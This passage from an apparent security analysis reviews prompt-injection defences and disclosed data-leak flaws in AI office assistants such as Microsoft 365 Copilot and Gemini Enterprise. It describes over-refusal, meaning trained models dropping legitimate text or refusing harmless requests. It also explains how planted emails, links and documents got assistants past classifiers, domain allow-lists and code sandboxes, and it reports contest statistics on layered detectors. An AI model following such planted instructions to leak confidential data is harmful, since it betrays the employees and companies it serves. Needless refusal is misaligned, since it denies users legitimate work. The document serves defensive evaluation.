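OpenAI reports no such loss from its training against GPT-Red, writing in its July announcement that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". It bases this claim on tests of general ability and on over-refusal tasks of its own design, but the announcement gives no figures.

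OpenAI's earlier *IH-Challenge* (2026) includes over-refusal tasks. These change the higher-ranking rule so that it no longer conflicts with the request, for example by allowing the model to reveal a PIN, and check whether the model complies. After training on *IH-Challenge*, a version of GPT-5 Mini did much better on these tasks, partly because it had trained on similar ones. Its scores for conversation and style fell slightly.

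Such a task can catch a model that refuses every request involving a PIN, but not one that leaves a sentence out of a translation or stops at a step described only in a ticket. General ability tests are also unlikely to detect these failures, since exam questions rarely contain instructions from a third party.

OpenAI's method may still reduce usefulness less than SecAlign's, because Wallace and colleagues also rewarded the model for finishing the user's task. A model that ignored useful documentation would probably have lost reward. But it would have lost reward for dropping an entire suspicious passage only if the task needed that passage.

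OpenAI had already used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors to train GPT-5.4. In the agent scenarios, the model resisted every planted action but ignored the planted text in about a third of cases. The study didn't include a version of GPT-5.4 without this training, so it can't show whether the training caused the omissions.

### A test that would show the cost

A better test would use pairs like the two tickets. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) already pairs each conflict between instructions with a harmless control and counts how often the model refuses the control. For delegated work, the two tickets should have the same wording and differ only in the records about the sender and recipient.

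The agent would earn credit for a pair only if it carried out the legitimate ticket and did not act on the hostile one. Agents that obey every ticket and agents that ignore every ticket would both score 50% on individual tickets but zero on pairs. The test should also ask the agent to translate each ticket, and both translations must keep the request.

Testers would need to run the same agent with and without the defence, because agents also fail for other reasons. They should count questions to the user separately from failures, and they should let the attacker revise the hostile ticket after each attempt. The agent also needs access to the records, because without them even a perfect model could only guess which ticket to follow.

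## What leaks in deployed products show

Benchmarks and contests use simulated companies, so their results may not predict what happens in real ones. The best public evidence on real products comes from security researchers who found flaws in office assistants already on sale. Researchers usually report flaws privately, wait for the vendor to fix them, and then publish. Many flaws also get a number in CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Most of the cases here concern Microsoft 365 Copilot.

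### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported a Copilot vulnerability called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search found the email, Copilot placed confidential data in its answer in a form that made the employee's browser send it to the outsider. Researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because the employee doesn't have to click on anything.

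As Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains, the attack could reach anything in the model's prompt. That included the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal sites. Four protections stood in the way, and all of them failed:

- Microsoft's injection classifier didn't flag the email, which read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an assistant.
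- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the code did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved service, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch an outside address on request.
- Copilot can name the sources of an answer, but the email got it to leave that reference out.

Laboratory tests would have predicted the classifier's failure. The failures in handling links and images were ordinary web security mistakes. Ravia does not list training against injection among the protections. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, and Ravia thinks the model's skill at following complicated instructions was critical to the attack.

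Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, mentions two reported changes to the software around the model. Copilot began to strip some kinds of links and images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's sources in certain contexts.

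Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This restriction is close to Meta's Rule of Two and has the same drawback. A sales manager who deals with strangers all day would lose much of the assistant's value.

Ravia writes that, according to Microsoft, the flaw affected no customers. The public record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed no exploitation. CISA made the assessment three days after the disclosure, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

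### GeminiJack

Noma Security found a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise in June 2025 and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The flaw, which also affected Google Cloud's Vertex AI Search, a product for building search tools, became public in December. The planted text could be in a document, a calendar invitation or an email, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that an attacker only had to send one.

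The outsider's text determined what Gemini searched for in the company's data. According to SC Media, Gemini then included an image in its answer, and the browser sent the search results to the attacker's domain when it tried to load that image. The browser contacted the attacker directly, without the approved Microsoft service that EchoLeak needed as a go-between. Any limits Google had placed on outgoing requests evidently did not cover this one.

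Google patched the flaw. Noma demonstrated the theft in a video, and SecurityWeek describes only data that attackers could have obtained. Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that detectors need to inspect everything that enters an agent's context, including tool outputs. The advice is sensible, but it would not have been enough for Copilot, whose classifier was already screening for injections when EchoLeak's email got past it.

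### SearchLeak

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which the security company Varonis published in June 2026, required the victim to click one link. The link went to a genuine Microsoft address and contained search text, which Copilot's enterprise search treated as instructions. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the attack could reach whatever the victim could open, including mail, calendar entries and company files. In the demonstration, Copilot leaked the title of an email, and email titles can contain login codes.

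Varonis had already used the same entry point in its Reprompt attack in January 2026. Reprompt affected the personal version of Copilot, and *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) noted that it did not affect enterprise customers. The researchers were surprised to find that the entry point also worked in the enterprise product.

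Two protections failed to stop the leak. Microsoft's code turned images in an answer into harmless text only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it and had already requested the image. The list of approved domains should have blocked that request, but it included Bing, which can be made to fetch images from other sites. EchoLeak had exploited a similar gap through a different Microsoft service.

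SearchLeak is hard for several defences to stop because the outsider's text arrived in the place meant for the employee's own request. A detector that screens retrieved documents would miss it. A model trained to give weight to role labels would presumably treat it as the user's instruction, and so would ROPE, which trusts the user's request. But a rule that checks whether the recipient may read the data, like the second rule in FIDES, would still apply.

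Microsoft states in its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), that it has fully mitigated the flaw. The advisory lists no exploitation and does not explain what Microsoft changed. Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5 out of 10 for severity, below EchoLeak's 9.3, partly because a SearchLeak victim has to click.

### ReLeak and ChatMate

On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click vulnerabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Each attack started with an email that got past Microsoft's injection protections, and each could reach any data the employee had permission to access.

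The three leaks differed in how the data left. In the first, Bing again fetched an image whose address contained the data. In the second, Copilot created a document containing an outside address, and Microsoft's background services opened that address while processing the file. In the third, the researchers got around the network isolation of the sandbox, the closed environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched the sandbox leak on September 17 and the other two in November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

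The security company Rubrik had also broken out of Copilot's code sandbox, in an attack called ChatMate. According to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese news report on a November 2026 briefing, the victim uploaded an ordinary-looking document with hidden instructions. This gave the attacker a two-way connection to the victim's Copilot, which they could ask for documents containing passwords. The sandbox had no internet access, but the machine it ran on did. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 reward.

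### What the vendors repaired

| Case | Protections that failed | What carried the data out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Injection classifier, link removal, approved domains, naming of sources | Microsoft Teams | Stripped some links and images from incoming content, and added options to exclude outside messages |
| GeminiJack | Any limits on where images load from | The employee's browser | Patched |
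| ChatMate | Isolation of the code sandbox | The machine under the sandbox | Repaired the container software |
| SearchLeak | Neutralising of images, approved domains | Bing | "Fully mitigated", without details |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Injection protections in all three, network isolation in one | Bing, background services, the code sandbox | Three separate patches |

The table covers seven flaws, counting ReLeak as three. At least two of them, EchoLeak and ChatMate, led to changes in the surrounding software, and none of these accounts mentions a retrained model or a better detector.

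All three ReLeak attacks began with a malicious email that got past the same protections. A model or classifier that reliably stopped such emails would have stopped all three attacks at once. But Microsoft patched the flaws on three dates over two months, so it probably blocked each route for leaking data separately.

This fits the pattern in Willison's list of older leaks, most of which vendors fixed by closing the channel that carried data out. It also gives some support to those who want limits in program code, because a closed channel stays closed however the next email is worded, while no detector is certain to catch every wording.

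But the cases also pose a problem for the same people. The list of approved domains was a limit in program code, and it worked as written. It approved whole domains, including some services that would forward a request to anybody. Information-flow control could fail in the same way. If the software recorded Bing or Teams as the recipient, and the company's rules treated Microsoft's services as internal, the check would approve the transfer. The label has to describe the data's final destination, which is hard to know when a large vendor's services call one another.

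The second leak through Bing suggests how hard this is in practice. In June, Varonis had advised companies to review every approved domain that fetches addresses on a user's behalf. In November, Microsoft patched another leak through Bing. Either the June fix had closed a different part of the chain, or it had left another way through. Copilot can now also create documents and run code, which gives data new routes out. The Cato researchers wrote that the same weakness creates more of these routes as Copilot gains more ways to act.

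ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that The Hacker News describes alongside Reprompt, leaked private data through the choice among addresses the attacker had prepared. No single address contained anything private, so the attack is a problem for checks that judge one address at a time, as OpenAI's Safe URL does.

The table probably exaggerates how much vendors rely on changes to the surrounding software. A vendor can update a classifier or switch to a newer model without publishing an advisory, but blocking a route through which data can leak is the kind of fix that gets a CVE record.

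### Whether anyone was harmed

No discoverer or vendor has named a victim in any of these cases, though headlines can give a different impression. The TechRadar article by Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, has a headline about a campaign to steal data from victims, but the hackers were Cato's researchers.

This is fairly good evidence against widespread theft through these flaws. It is weaker evidence against a few targeted thefts, because the attacks left victims little to notice. Copilot's answer didn't mention the EchoLeak email, and ChatMate's victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document. In Reprompt, the attacker's server sent most of the commands after the first prompt, so Varonis warned that nobody could tell from that prompt what data had been taken. The vendors' logs are probably the best record, but customers have to rely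 on the vendor's account of what they contain.

### What disclosed flaws can and can't support

EchoLeak and ReLeak don't show that injection classifiers are ineffective, because a researcher whose attack is stopped has no leak to publish. Suppose researchers try 1,000 emails, the classifier stops 990, and the other ten all lead to leaks. Every published case will include a failed classifier, just as it would if the classifier had stopped nothing. Published leaks therefore can't give a failure rate for any protection that an attack has to pass.

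The reports also cover products unevenly. Varonis found another attack chain in the personal Copilot in August 2026, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* calls CoSnitch. A less popular assistant may have no similar reports only because nobody has looked. The named cases are incomplete even for Copilot, since Microsoft issued a separate 2026 advisory for CVE-2026-26129, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, with the same title as the one for SearchLeak.

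The researchers who found these flaws also have commercial interests. Ravia's post ends by recommending guardrails that Aim Labs had developed, and Varonis sells data security. Their wider conclusions, such as the Cato team's view that Microsoft has made too little progress, therefore deserve less weight. The flaws themselves are hard to doubt, since the vendors patched them.

The cases show that these failures can happen together. In EchoLeak, a single email got past every protection Microsoft had put in its way. The same product leaked by similar means in 2026, after Microsoft had had a year to learn from the first case. A company deciding whether to connect an assistant to its confidential files can reasonably plan for another such flaw, though it can't calculate from these cases how often one will appear.

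### Several defences on one simulated mailbox

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest recorded the failed attempts that disclosures leave out. Across two rounds, 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to a simulated mail assistant. The first round ran from December 2024 to early February 2025, so Aim Labs was bypassing Copilot's classifier around the time contestants were bypassing a similar Microsoft one.

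To succeed, an email had to reach the model, evade the defence, and make the assistant send a message with the right recipient and content. In the first round, about 3,000 of 371,000 emails (less than 1%) did. The detectors flagged about 21,400 others that had made the assistant produce the right message, so they stopped roughly 88% of the emails that would otherwise have worked. Only 1.7% of the emails that escaped detection produced the right message, compared with 11.7% of the detected ones. Making an email look innocent seems to reduce the attacker's control over the assistant.

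In some scenarios, Abdelnabi and colleagues switched on every defence together: spotlighting, a text classifier, TaskTracker and a language model acting as judge. When the goal was to steal the profit forecast from the GPT-4o-mini assistant, 16.6% of the teams that tried beat the full stack, compared with 31.8% for the judge alone. Had the defences failed independently, multiplying their separate rates would give

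0.600 × 0.440 × 0.529 × 0.318 ≈ 4.4%.

The estimate is rough because teams chose which scenarios to attempt. Still, the real rate was almost four times higher, probably because a team that can beat one defence is more likely to beat the others. Adding layers helped a lot, but less than simple multiplication suggests.

The defences also differed in how much work it took to beat them. Teams that succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. Contestants were not penalised for failing and learned which stage had stopped them. A real attacker would usually learn much less, and about 500 emails would give a company many chances to notice the attack if it was monitoring for one.

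For the second round, Microsoft updated the detectors, added defensive instructions and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. No contestant then beat the full stack around GPT-4o-mini. This was the contest's best result for combined defences, but the second round left out the data-theft scenario. Contestants only had to make the assistant send a fixed word to a fixed address. Abdelnabi and colleagues also can't tell which changes helped, because they made so many at once.

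The text classifier improved modestly. The updated version caught 67.8% of the first round's working attacks, up from 60.4% for the old version. It caught only 48.7% of the second round's, a lower rate than the old version had achieved against the first round's.

When the organisers replayed the 25,323 working attacks from the first round, the detectors together caught 99.8% and missed about 50. None of the detectors raised a false alarm on the harmless synthetic emails, but the organisers had calibrated them on only 300 such emails, too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a large company.

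Attacks succeeded far more often in the contest than on the benchmarks. Meta-SecAlign had let through fewer than 5% of attacks on AgentDojo and SEP, but 32% of the contest's attacks worked on it. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on agent benchmarks, but 22.8% of the contest's attacks succeeded against it even with high reasoning. The human-written emails were much more varied than the benchmarks' templates, and many of them read like ordinary office mail, as EchoLeak's email did. Later models did better against a different set of attacks. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new emails from a list of the contestants' techniques and did not revise any that failed. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

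The contest's assistant could leak data only by calling its mail tool, and the organisers tested no limits on where messages could go. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email on its own at the time of EchoLeak. The data leaked because of how the browser displayed the answer. The contest would not have counted a profit forecast leaked that way.
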